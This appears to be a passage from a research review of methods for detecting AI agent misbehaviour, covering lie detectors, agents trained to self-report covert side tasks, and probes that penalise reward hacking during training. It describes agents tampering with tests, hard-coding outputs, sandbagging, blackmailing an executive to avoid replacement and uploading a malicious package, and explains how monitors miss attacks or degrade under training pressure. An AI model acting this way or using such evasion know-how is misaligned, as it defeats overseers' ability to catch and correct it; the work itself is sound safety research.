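This is probably a coincidence. The detectors reached 0.95 on the lie types they had trained on, with labels from the same review, so random errors can't have affected much more than 5% of those labels. But if GPT-5 consistently labels a certain harmless kind of answer as a lie in one setting, a detector can learn that mistake during training and score higher for it on an in-distribution test. The mistake doesn't help in another setting, where GPT-5 makes different ones. Such errors would both raise the 0.95 and lower the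 0.70 to 0.75.

### Asking the model or asking an observer

Before doing any training, Hopkins and colleagues compared asking a model "Did you lie?" with showing it the conversation as a transcript and asking whether the AI in it had lied. The third-person question worked better for models of all sizes. The researchers suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character, and that asking in the third person removes this obstacle.

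The basic prompts differed in other ways too. The self-report prompt included the system message and a list of definitions of lying, and allowed only a one-letter answer. The third-person prompt included neither, but let the model write out its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 100. Martin and Roger found that immediate answers can be much worse than reasoned ones in untrained models, so the gap may have little to do with who is being judged. A second pair of prompts is more comparable because both included definitions and let the model reason, but their scales still differed.

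*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison using Anthropic's Claude models. Quoting the transcript to the model worked better for detecting lies than asking a follow-up question in the same conversation. Telling the model that the quoted text was its own made no difference, so the benefit seems to come from presenting the conversation as material to judge. There was also no sign that the models had private knowledge to draw on when told that the lie was theirs.

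Models that have not been trained to report their own misconduct can also raise false alarms. Cooney and colleagues asked models about hidden behaviours they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, confessed to four such behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Wang and colleagues also got some transfer from fine-tuning. They trained models to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception, including by admitting earlier lies. None of the training examples came from their five test settings. The AUROC for recognising the model's own lies rose from 0.82 to 0.88, though the best result also relied on a special prompt. The gain is modest, but the test settings included models trained specifically to lie. The training examples were full written confessions instead of one-letter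 verdicts, which may have given the model more to learn from.

### A tool for reporting sabotage

Lee and colleagues gave the agent a tool called report_scheming() and trained it to call the tool while it was misbehaving, rather than asking it for a verdict on what it had said. They wanted covert misbehaviour to trigger reporting out of habit, without changing the agent's goals. They reasoned that models struggle to suppress strong habits of continuing a pattern, which is also why people can so often talk them into breaking their rules.

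The training data came from 45 synthetic environments where researchers instructed agents to pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's task. A labeller with access to the full instructions marked each tool call that served the side task. The researchers inserted a report next to each of these calls and fine-tuned each model on the resulting transcripts. After filtering, each model's training set had about 400 pairs of contrasting transcripts.

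They tested the agents in 15 other environments from three existing benchmarks, which cover writing code, administering Linux machines and office work. Some of these offered up to 70 tools, and the transcripts were about twice as long as those in training. The main measure is the rate of undetected successful attacks:

undetected attack rate = P(attack succeeds) × P(no detection, given that it succeeds)

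| Agent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

After training, GPT-4.1 still carried out attacks about as often when instructed to, so refusals don't explain the fall in this rate. If nothing detected the attacks before training, the drop from 56% to 6% means the agent reported roughly 89% of its successful attacks. The same calculation gives 58% for GPT-4.1 mini and 78% for Gemini, assuming their attacks also succeeded as often as before.

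Not changing the agent's behaviour also avoided side effects. When the researchers instead trained a model to ignore hidden side tasks, its compliance with harmless system instructions fell from 97% to 4%, because it had learned to ignore any instruction that looked like a side task.

### Self-reports compared with trained monitors

Lee and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 as a separate monitor, with a threshold that allowed a 5% false alarm rate. Self-reporting left fewer successful attacks undetected than this monitor did, even when the monitor could read the agent's private reasoning. Self-reporting also did better than monitors trained on the same transcripts as the agent. This is the most direct comparison between training a monitor and training the agent.

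The two methods caught partly different attacks. The GPT-4.1 monitor missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. Self-reports were most useful when no single step looked suspicious, as when an agent hid a backdoor in ordinary code or kept booking slightly more expensive flights to favour one airline. The monitor did as well or better when an agent downloaded malware, because the command itself reveals the attack. When the researchers searched for prompts that defeated each defence, neither was fully robust on its own, but the combination was harder to defeat.

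The agents almost never reported harmless work. If this held in deployment, where misbehaviour is rare, it would be a large advantage over a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate. The strength of this evidence depends on the number and kind of harmless runs. For example, no false reports in 300 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of 1%. Runs with an innocent second instruction in the system prompt are the most informative, because an agent might have learned to report any second task.

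### Misbehaviour that nobody instructed

In these tests, the agent had read an instruction to misbehave, while the monitor had to infer that instruction from the agent's actions. The agent could therefore have learned simply to call the tool whenever its instructions contain a hidden side task. That rule would not catch an agent that forms a harmful plan by itself.

Lee and colleagues tested for this with a scenario in which the agent manages a company's email. Its prompt gives it the goal of serving American interests but doesn't tell it to misbehave. The agent discovers that an executive wants to replace it, and it can blackmail him, leak confidential information or cancel an emergency rescue. Agents trained only on instructed side tasks also reported misbehaviour here, so they must have learned more than to recognise an instruction. They reported it more reliably as the training set grew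 from 42 to 395 pairs.

However, this is only one family of scenarios, and the misconduct in it is flagrant. Blackmailing an executive is hard to interpret as anything else, but an agent that quietly chooses the test that makes its own code look best might not classify this as scheming, and would then have no reason to call the tool.

### Why the results might differ

The lie detectors and the reporting agents differ in at least five ways.

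| Difference | Lie detectors | Reporting agents | Has anyone tested its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was new in the test | The type of lie | Mainly the environment | Not directly |
| Model | Gemma-3, up to 27 billion parameters | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | In part |
| Source of the labels | A contradiction with a neutral answer, reviewed by GPT-5 | A side task that the researchers had assigned | In part |
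| Instruction to misbehave | In some settings | In all but one set of tests | Yes, for the agents |
| Time of the report | Afterwards | During the act | In part |

How much the test differs from the training data may matter most. Lee and colleagues used new environments, but most of their tests involved the same basic misconduct as in training, a covert side task. Storf and colleagues also found that monitors can improve in new environments when the definition of misbehaviour stays the same. Hopkins and colleagues instead tested detectors on lies of a different type from those they were trained on. An equivalent test for the agents would be to train them to report only data theft, for example, and then check whether they report backdoors. The email scenario partly does this, since blackmail is quite unlike most side tasks.

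The choice of model probably contributed. In the agent experiment, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini gained less than GPT-4.1. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models and found that all their detectors worked better on more capable ones, though only for lies that a prompt had induced. Gemma 3 27B was among the least capable of these models on the index they used. Their probe on "Did you lie?" still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78 on it, so even a weak model's activations contain some usable information about its lies. However, these lies and the probe's training data all concerned trivia.

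The labels for the agents are more reliable because the researchers had assigned the side tasks and could identify the actions that served them, without having to establish what the agent believed. The experiment with verified beliefs suggests that better labels alone would not make lie detection work, but nobody has repeated the Gemma training with such labels.

Access to the instruction can't be the whole explanation either. The agents reported misbehaviour that no instruction had asked for, and the lie detectors could sometimes see an explicit instruction to lie. This was the case in a set of debate scenarios that Hopkins and colleagues describe as trivial to detect for anyone who can read the system prompt.

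Training models to report misbehaviour after the event has had some success. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to follow each answer with a confession, and rewarded the confession only for honesty. In most tests outside the training data, the trained model admitted bad behaviour more often. The exception was sandbagging, which the lie detectors had also failed to catch. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below a score that would have prevented its release.

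A model writing a confession can draw on its internal computations from the original task, including any it never put into words. When Barak and colleagues wrote, it was not known whether this makes its reports more accurate. Researchers could test this by having a model confess on behalf of another model and comparing the results. They could also separate the effect of the model from that of the task by training Gemma 3 27B to use the reporting tool, or GPT-4.1 to recognise half of the lie types.

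## Detecting reward hacking while the agent is trained against the detector

A developer with a detector for reward hacking can lower the agent's reward whenever the detector flags an attempt. The agent may then stop cheating or learn to cheat in ways the detector misses. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with trained monitors, mostly probes, that read a coding agent's internal states. With a strong enough penalty, cheating nearly disappeared and the probes stayed fairly accurate. Separately, detectors trained only on successful cheating rated failed attempts to cheat as less suspicious than honest work, a failure that the agent's adaptation did not cause.

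### Three claims about adaptation

A claim that a monitor is robust can rest on quite different tests:

- Detection of unseen fixed attacks. Researchers run the monitor on finished transcripts that were not in its training data. Most of the tests described so far are of this kind, including the planted instructions that Martin and Roger inserted into finished transcripts.
- Detection after training pressure. The monitor's score affects the agent's training, so the agent's behaviour shifts towards whatever the monitor scores as harmless. The agent doesn't need to know that the monitor exists.
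- Detection of an agent that knows of the monitor. Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, found that detection gets substantially worse when agents know that someone is monitoring them.

Success on one of these tests doesn't imply success on another. HackTrace mainly provides evidence about detection after training pressure, for one agent model on one type of task. The agent's prompts don't mention a detector.

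### How the transcripts were made and labelled

The agent is Qwen3-8B, an open model that several of the earlier experiments also used. It receives a competitive programming problem and a file of visible tests, then has up to three turns to write a program and see the test results. In one version of the environment, the agent can edit the tests as well as its program. In the other, the tests are read-only, so the agent can cheat only inside the program, for example by printing the expected outputs (hard-coding). Twelve hidden tests per problem show whether the program really works, but the detectors never see them.

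The researchers openly encouraged cheating in their prompts after 160 runs with a plainer prompt produced none. They told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in the read-only prompt they added that printing the expected outputs would count as success.

This gave 173,561 transcripts. GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of them after reading the problem, the files and the test results. A rule labelled the other 36,661 harmless because the program failed the visible tests and the agent had not tampered with the tests. The rule seems to have been reliable, since GPT-5.4 found only 5 cheats among 901 of these transcripts. A human annotator, who used a language model to help read the code, checked 305 test transcripts and agreed with 97% of the labels.

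In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) labelled transcripts by whether they came from a model trained to hack or a control model. A probe can score well on such labels by identifying which model produced a transcript, as the sandbagging detector in Lin and colleagues' experiment did. Jiang and colleagues took all their transcripts from one model and labelled each by its content.

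### AUROC within each problem

The researchers split the data by programming problem. The training set has 133,009 transcripts from 375 problems, and the test set has 40,552 transcripts from 315 other problems. If attempts at the same problem appeared in both sets, a detector could memorise what honest solutions to that problem look like.

Even on new problems, a detector can get a high AUROC by recognising which problems lead to more cheating. Suppose the agent cheats in nine of ten attempts at a hard problem and one of ten attempts at an easy problem. A detector that scores every attempt at the hard problem 1 and every attempt at the easy problem 0 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty attempts, but it can't tell a cheating attempt from an honest one at the same problem.

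Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated AUROC separately for each problem and took the average:

within-problem AUROC = sum of the AUROCs of the individual problems / number of problems

In the example, all attempts at the same problem have the same score, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.5. Of the 315 test problems, 239 had both honest and cheating attempts and could be included.

The difference also appears in the real data. A small language model fine-tuned to detect successful cheating scored 0.929 across all transcripts with editable tests, but only 0.737 among transcripts of the same problem. Three problems accounted for 80% of the successes, so recognising those problems would have helped the model score well across all transcripts.

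### A deleted test under two labels

Each transcript has two labels. The attempt label marks it as harmful if the final files show cheating, whether or not the cheating worked. The success label also requires that the visible tests pass and a hidden test fails.

Suppose the agent's program fails a visible test, and the agent deletes that test instead of fixing the bug. If the program passes the remaining visible tests but fails the hidden ones, both labels mark the transcript as harmful. If the program also fails another visible test, the attempt label still marks the transcript as harmful. But the deletion achieved nothing, so the success label puts the transcript in the same class as one where the agent didn't cheat and its program didn't work.

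The researchers trained the same detectors on each label. The table shows within-problem AUROC on problems with editable tests for the four detectors that read internal states. The first three belong to HackTrace. The fourth, the self-report probe, comes from earlier work. It reads the model's state after the model is given the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes".

| Detector | Trained on successes, tested on successes | Trained on successes, tested on attempts | Trained on attempts, tested on attempts |
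|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on averaged and final states | 0.987 | 0.303 | 0.962 |
| Probe on the eight most suspicious tokens | 0.968 | 0.650 | 0.981 |
| Probes that reread the finished files | 0.927 | 0.133 | 0.998 |
| Self-report probe | 0.882 | 0.149 | 0.990 |

Three of the four detectors did much worse than chance at detecting attempts, though any of them would have satisfied a developer who tested only on successful cheating. A score of 0.133 means that the detector rated the honest transcript as more suspicious than the cheating one in about 87% of pairs.

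### Why the label caused the failure

When the agent could edit the tests, only 294 of the 11,003 cheating attempts in the training data succeeded. The success label marks the other 10,709 as harmless, so a detector trained on this label largely learns to classify test tampering as harmless.

The detectors might also have failed because they had seen too little test tampering, since almost 98% of the successes in the full training set came from the read-only version. To rule this out, Jiang and colleagues trained only on transcripts with editable tests and used 294 harmful examples for each label. When tested on attempts, the probes on the agent's states during generation scored 0.941 after training on attempts and 0.435 after training on successes. The self-report probe scored 0.990 and 0.177. The transcripts and the number of harmful examples were comparable, so the remaining difference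 comes from the label.

Removing failed attempts from the harmless examples used to train the success-trained detectors raised their scores to only 0.509 and 0.648. Labelling failed attempts as harmless was therefore part of the problem, but the detectors also needed to see them labelled as cheating. What the detectors learned about successful cheating did not carry over to failed attempts, even though the agent was tampering with tests in both cases.

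In the read-only version, about 79% of the cheating attempts in the training data succeeded, so the attempt and success labels mostly agreed and the choice between them mattered much less. The probe on the eight most suspicious tokens scored 0.997 on attempts, whichever label it was trained on. The failure also recurred in a different agent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when it could edit the tests. The same type of probe scored 0.920 on attempts after training on attempts and 0.573 after training on successes.

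Success labels are appealing because running hidden tests is easier and more objective than judging what an agent tried to do. Storf and colleagues avoided choosing between success and attempt labels by leaving failed sabotage out of their tests. With attempt labels, it is hard to decide what counts as an attempt. In many of the failed attempts, the agent emptied the test file and submitted no program. GPT-5.4 labelled nearly all of these as cheating, but some could be botched answers.

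### From test tampering to hard-coding

Jiang and colleagues also tested transfer between kinds of cheating. They trained probes only on transcripts with editable tests, where nearly all the cheating was test tampering, and evaluated them on transcripts with read-only tests, where the agent cheated inside its program.

| How the probe combines its scores over the tokens | Test tampering | Cheating inside the program | Cheating inside the program, after training on both kinds |
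|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight highest | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| Average of all | 0.963 | 0.785 | 0.997 |
| Highest average over 32 neighbouring tokens | 0.974 | 0.770 | 0.997 |
| Average with learned weights | 0.990 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| Last token only | 0.962 | 0.592 | 0.995 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs training on the kinds of cheating it is meant to catch. Most of these probes support that conclusion, but the one that averages the eight highest scores performed almost as well on the new kind of cheating. The way a probe combines scores strongly affected how well it transferred, though it hardly mattered on the kind of cheating used in training. A developer who had only examples of test tampering might well have picked the probe with learned weights, which did best on test tampering and second worst on the new kind.

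The developer could also have prompted a monitor instead of training one. The same Qwen3-8B model, asked whether the submission took a shortcut, scored 0.995 when the tests were read-only but only 0.672 when they were editable. Training therefore helped much more with detecting test tampering than with detecting hard-coding. The prompted monitor also took about ten times as long per transcript as the probes.

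Much of the cheating was also easy to detect without a language model. A simple classifier using 22 features of the final files, such as whether the tests had changed and whether expected outputs appeared in the program, scored 0.985 across both versions. Adding these features to the probes raised the score to 0.997, and the combined detector caught 99% of the cheating at a 1% false alarm rate. These scores may not carry over to an agent with an incentive to hide its cheating.

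### Transcripts made with other prompts

The original prompts encouraged cheating, so a detector might depend on how the agent behaves when it has permission to cheat. To test this, the researchers collected two more sets of transcripts on the test problems without that permission and applied the detectors without retraining them.

In the read-only version, the share of cheating transcripts fell from 22% to 0.9%, or 37 out of 4,000. At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the main test set, the probe on the eight most suspicious tokens caught 73% of these cheats (about 27) and flagged about 0.1% of the honest transcripts (about 4). That is a good ratio of correct to false flags for behaviour this rare. However, the 37 cheats came from only ten problems, so the detection rate could be quite different on other problems.

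With editable tests, removing the permission from the prompt did not make the agent cheat less. It cheated in 19.5% of the 3,040 new transcripts, compared with 16.3% of the main test set. The same probe caught 82% of the cheats, but its false alarm rate was 3%, three times the rate expected from the threshold, which had been chosen on a different set of transcripts. The model and the problems were the same in both sets, and the prompts differed by only the removed phrase.

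### Turning the score into a penalty

For the training experiments, Jiang and colleagues used GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent makes eight attempts at one problem. The method compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight, then changes the agent's weights to make the better attempts more likely. The reward was

reward = pass − λ × score

where pass is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, score is the detector's output between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, a cheating program that passes and has a score of 0.9 earns 1 − 9 = −8. An honest program that fails and has a score of 0.02 earns −0.2, so cheating no longer pays.

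The tests were read-only throughout, so these runs don't cover deleted or rewritten tests. Training lasted 120 steps, and the researchers regularly evaluated the agent on 60 problems it hadn't trained on. The table shows the results with the HackTrace probes.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Cheating share of passing solutions | Honest passing solutions, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82–91% | 5–8% |
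| 2 or 10 | 1–5% | 27–32% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |

One of the settings without a penalty has a cheating share of 85.1% in the main results and 93.4% in the detailed results. The fall in cheating is large with either figure.

The weak penalties failed even though the detector recognised the cheating. With λ = 0.5, cheating programs that passed had an average detector score of 0.88, so they still received a reward of about 0.56, while failed attempts received about −0.08. These runs included problems whose visible tests required a wrong answer. No honest program could pass those tests, so cheating still brought the highest reward. With λ = 1, cheating disappeared in the runs that continued to step 360.

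*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also computes a cheating score from the agent's hidden states, but uses it to reduce the credit a cheating attempt gets in the weight update.

### Checking for cheating without the detector

Jiang and colleagues measured the cheating by having GPT-5.4 judge the passing solutions. They gave it the problem, the visible tests, the program and the program's output on six of the hidden tests. If they had used the detector to measure the cheating, the low rates would mean little, because an agent that had learned to get past the detector would look honest.

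There is good evidence that language models can detect reward hacking when it is obvious. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) compared a language-model judge with hidden tests and human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. But GPT-5.4 also labelled the transcripts used to train the HackTrace probes, so the probes and the final count may both miss the hacks that it misses.

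The hidden tests are a more independent check because they involve no judgement by a language model. Under the penalty, 16% to 17% of attempts produced programs that passed the hidden tests and that GPT-5.4 judged honest, compared with 3% to 6% without it, so the agent really did solve more problems.

In the same figures, another 9% to 12% of attempts failed hidden tests despite passing the visible ones and being judged honest by GPT-5.4. Most of these probably had ordinary bugs. But if they were all cheats that GPT-5.4 missed, the true cheating share under the penalty would be around 40%, so the 1% to 5% figure depends a good deal on how accurate GPT-5.4 is as a judge.

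The cheating share can also be low because the agent has stopped solving tasks. In one set of runs with λ = 10, the penalty came from a self-report probe trained on an earlier, less complete set of labels. Late in the first 120 steps, this penalty deducted an average of 1.99 points from honest programs that passed, more than the 1 point they earned for passing. The share of attempts with an empty program rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360. Almost no cheating remained, but the agent honestly passed the visible tests in only 2% of attempts.

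A self-report probe trained on the completed labels avoided this collapse. With the HackTrace probe trained on the same early labels, the average share of empty programs stayed between 17% and 26%, although in one of the ten runs the agent almost stopped submitting programs. Developers who use a penalty like this should track both how much the agent solves and how often it cheats.

### Detector accuracy as the agent changed

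To check whether the detectors still worked, the researchers calculated each detector's AUROC on the passing solutions from the agent it was helping to train. The table shows four detectors with λ = 10, and the runs with the last two ended at step 240.

| Detector used as the penalty | Steps 61–120 | Steps 121–240 | Steps 241–360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the eight most suspicious tokens | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
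| Self-report probe, completed labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 22 features of the final files | 1.00 | 0.98 | – |
| Word frequencies | 0.68 | 0.14 | – |

The probe on the eight most suspicious tokens started at an AUROC of 0.999 and remained useful. The later values are uncertain because the penalty left so few cheats to detect. For example, the value for steps 61 to 120 is based on 36 cheats and has a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.00. The remaining cheats are also likely to be the hardest for the probe to detect, since the penalty discourages those it detects. AUROC would therefore probably drop somewhat even if the agent had learned no new way to evade the probe.

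The AUROC of the detector based on word frequencies fell from 0.96 to 0.14. Cheating returned, and after step 120 it made up 46% of the passing solutions in training. A HackTrace probe that was not used in those runs still flagged 96% of the cheats that the word detector scored as harmless.

The classifier using 22 features of the files also kept working during training, at least for 240 steps, so a detector doesn't seem to need to read internal states. Hard-coding leaves the expected outputs in the program, and several of the features detect them. Whether a detector keeps working seems to depend on whether it relies on something the agent needs in order to cheat. Other kinds of reward hacking may not leave a sign that is as easy to detect.

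### A similar result with another agent

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to combine numbers to reach a target and could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this, and the agent solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly.

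The effect carried over to chess puzzles, where the agent opened the file containing the answer in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% before any training. The researchers did not train the agent on chess, so this result shows that the agent's honesty transferred but does not show whether the detector would.

Fel and colleagues also tested how training the agent affects a probe's accuracy. They ran the same held-out transcripts through the agent at different stages of training, so any change in accuracy came from changes in the agent's internal states. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 when the probe's score only affected the reward. It fell to 0.57, close to chance, when training also adjusted the agent's weights directly to lower the score. Jiang and colleagues used the score only in the reward, which may be one reason their probes kept working.

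Training a new linear probe restored accuracy to between 0.97 and 0.98 in every case. The agent's internal states still contained the information about cheating, but the old probe no longer detected it well. Retraining the probe may not require new labels, since a developer can run old labelled transcripts through the updated agent.

### Why penalties failed in other experiments

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems where it could cheat by replacing the function that runs the tests. When they used a probe or a prompted monitor as a simple penalty, the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

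One possible reason is the strength of the penalty. Their standard penalty was about as large as the reward for a correct answer. At that strength, the HackTrace runs also still had 30% cheating after 120 steps. Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties suppressed more cheating. But when they doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the score, 40% of runs ended with an agent whose answers were almost all wrong.

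The probe's training data probably mattered more. The standard probe was trained on other datasets, while the HackTrace probes were trained on examples of the same model cheating on the same kind of problem. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on transcripts from three of their own unpenalised runs, it suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. But training still lowered the probe's scores in the new runs, so the probe might have stopped suppressing cheating if training had continued.

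A test in which the agent wrote short biographies shows the problem more directly. The reward favoured detail, so the agent learned to invent facts. A probe caught 68% of the invention in its own training data but only about 30% of what emerged during the agent's training. Even after the researchers improved how they applied the probe, it reduced the behaviour by only 9 percentage points.

Monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted which ones would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the correct answer except in a random 10% or 30% of cases. These did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors leave the agent no pattern to learn. Wong and colleagues estimate that, with the 90% accurate version, honest attempts still earned more reward on average than cheating, about 1.25 compared with 0.8.

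A second monitor kept out of training can also lose accuracy. When an agent was trained against one prompted monitor, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other language models with the same prompt fell by 30% to 34%, even though they had not been used in the training. The held-back probe in the HackTrace runs probably did better because it read internal states, while the detector it was backing up read only text. A developer who wants an independent check during training should therefore choose one that relies on different evidence and test it on transcripts the agent produces after training.

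## Why there are so few tests of transfer

A test of transfer needs labelled examples of at least two kinds of misbehaviour, a model that researchers can train, and enough transcripts to tell a real gain from chance. All of these are hard to get, and solving one problem often makes another worse. For instance, the quickest way to get more examples is to tell agents to misbehave, but agents that follow such instructions are often so easy to catch that training a monitor can improve detection only a little.

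### Rare misbehaviour and instructed substitutes

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside computer systems, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others. Misbehaviour in general could be much more common, because the search looked for only one kind and Claude may have missed some cases. But four examples are too few to train a monitor on, let alone to test it on a different kind of misbehaviour.

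Researchers therefore instruct agents to misbehave, as Storf and colleagues did, but agents don't always comply. In an experiment by METR, OpenAI's o3-pro almost always refused to install a package with a known security hole, and it often refused even to install and run a harmless tool. Test sets made this way will tend to contain fewer examples from models that refuse more often.

Even when an agent complies with an instruction to misbehave, its transcript is only a substitute for one of real misbehaviour. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) defines what a developer wants to know before releasing an agent as the probability that the monitor will fail to flag the transcript with the agent's first dangerous action. Nobody has examples of that action before release. Test transcripts differ from the real one because the agent has received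 an instruction it won't receive in real use, it works in an environment built for testing, and the researchers have chosen the harm. An incident involving an earlier model is more realistic, but a new model may behave differently.

Instructions can also leave traces that make a monitor appear to transfer when it hasn't. An agent whose prompt mentions a "side task" is more likely to use those words in its reasoning, code comments or variable names. Researchers remove the prompt before the monitor reads the transcript, but these traces remain, and Griffin and colleagues found that monitors often quote them when they flag an agent. A monitor fine-tuned on instructed backdoors could learn to look for such phrases and then catch instructed data theft as well, without getting any better at catching an agent that steals data without being told to.

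Martin and Roger's measurement of transfer from hacking requests to agent sabotage is less open to this doubt, because their chatbot conversations didn't come from agents with secret instructions. But the monitor they used for comparison was trained on agents that had been given such instructions. If that monitor learned to detect traces of the instructions, its score was too high, and the hacking data recovered more than 75% of the genuine gain.

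### How the choice of attacks changes a monitor's apparent quality

Griffin and colleagues tested how much a monitor's miss rate depends on which attacks researchers choose. An attack here is a transcript in which an agent tries to complete a harmful side task. The monitor, which OpenAI had previously used in production, was GPT-5.4 with a prompt from OpenAI. Because this was a prompted monitor, the experiment did not measure transfer from training, but trained monitors face the same problem of choosing test data.

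The researchers kept the monitor and the tasks the same and changed only how they produced the attacks. They started with two existing prompts, then used three methods that improved attacks over several rounds, here called A, B and C. They developed all the attacks without feedback from the GPT-5.4 monitor. The table gives the highest miss rate they found with each method in two settings.

| Source of the attacks | Cloud server configuration | Software development |
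|---|---|---|
| Existing prompts | 0.5% | 0% |
| Method A | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Method B | 20.8% | 0.7% |
| Method C | 23.0% | 16.2% |

The monitor would have looked almost perfect if the researchers had tested it only on the existing prompts. They found stronger attacks only after several weeks of little success. A team with a shorter deadline could have stopped before then and reported that the monitor was robust.

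The methods also exposed different weaknesses in the monitor. On a side task that removed a login safeguard, the monitor missed 74% of the attacks from method C and none of the others. On a task that opened restricted accounts to the internet, it missed a third of the attacks from method B and none from method C. These figures come from only 18 to 45 runs each, but the differences are large. A developer who used method B to decide what extra training data to collect would have found no weakness on the login task.

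Neither 0.5% nor 23% is simply the correct miss rate. Griffin and colleagues argue that evaluators need to explain why their attacks are informative about real use, and they call this explanation a legitimacy argument. Developers often argue that their tests are conservative, meaning that the attacks are harder than anything expected in practice, so a monitor that copes with them should cope with real misbehaviour. This argument works only if the monitor does well, because when it does badly, the developer can dismiss the attacks as unrealistic. If the attacks are mild, it is also hard to show that the test was conservative.

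Traces of the instructions can make an attack either easier or harder to detect, so avoiding the obvious ones doesn't fully solve the problem. In some transcripts, the agent appeared to believe that the user had asked for the side task. The monitor sometimes concluded that the agent had imagined the request and made an honest mistake, and did not flag the behaviour.

In a real incident during a security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, while repeatedly describing its environment as a simulation. Griffin and colleagues report that when Anthropic later ran its offline monitoring system on the incident, the system flagged about 1% of the actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it. Griffin and colleagues know of no published set of attacks that had produced this kind of reasoning, so a monitor trained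 on those sets would presumably have had no examples of it.

The agent in the experiment, Qwen 3.8 27B, was less capable than the monitor, whereas companies often run agents at least as capable as their monitors. The main test also used only 30 tasks. These limits don't weaken the finding that the choice of attacks matters, but they make it uncertain how large the effect would be in other settings.

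### Judges with the same blind spots as the monitor

Once researchers have transcripts, someone has to label them. Language models are the cheapest labellers, but one that relies on the same text and the same signs of misbehaviour as the monitor will tend to miss the same cases.

Suppose 100 transcripts contain misbehaviour and an AI judge detects it in 80 of them. A monitor based on a similar model flags 72 of those 80, but only 2 of the 20 that the judge missed. The judge's labels give the monitor a detection rate of 72/80, or 90%, and count the 2 extra catches as false alarms. The true detection rate is 74/100, or 74%. If the monitor's errors were independent of the judge's, it would flag about 18 of those 20, and the 90% estimate would be correct. The estimate is therefore wrong mainly when the monitor and the judge make the same mistakes, and an evaluator can't tell from the labels whether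 they do.

A monitor trained on these labels is also trained to treat the 20 overlooked cases as harmless. This is partly why the HackTrace detectors trained on success labels did so badly at catching failed attempts to cheat.

Tests of transfer are especially vulnerable to the judge's mistakes, because a new kind of misbehaviour may be as unfamiliar to the judge as it is to the monitor. If the judge recognises only the obvious cases, an untrained monitor will probably catch most of them too, so the test can't measure whether training helps with the subtle ones.

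Storf and colleagues used code checks for their test data, which avoid this problem but work only for some side tasks. A program can verify that a logging function no longer works, but not that an agent deliberately gave poor research advice. The most reliable labels therefore exist only for some kinds of misbehaviour, which limits how different the training and test data can be.

Human labels are slower to produce and also contain errors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Automatic labels can be worse. In the lie-detection study by Hopkins and colleagues, GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the automatic labels when it reviewed them.

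### Limits on training and on sharing data

Researchers outside the large companies also have trouble training the models they would most like to use. Storf and colleagues could not compare prompting and fine-tuning on the closed models they had used as monitors in their main experiments, because content screening on the leading companies' fine-tuning services rejected the team's data about scheming. Such work is sometimes possible, since Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on transcripts of agents with hidden side tasks, but a team can't count on it.

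Most studies of trained monitors have used small open models. These have plenty of room to improve, but some of the improvement may be in skills that larger models already have, such as giving a sensible answer in a single token. To test whether training helps a frontier model detect new misbehaviour, researchers would need to work at the company that makes the model or get its permission.

Storf and colleagues don't publish their synthetic transcripts, because the data could help someone study how to evade monitors. They share them with AI safety researchers who need them to build on the work. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means another team can't simply download the training set and check the result. A team that generates its own transcripts from the same definition will get different ones, so if its result differs, the data or the training method could be the cause.

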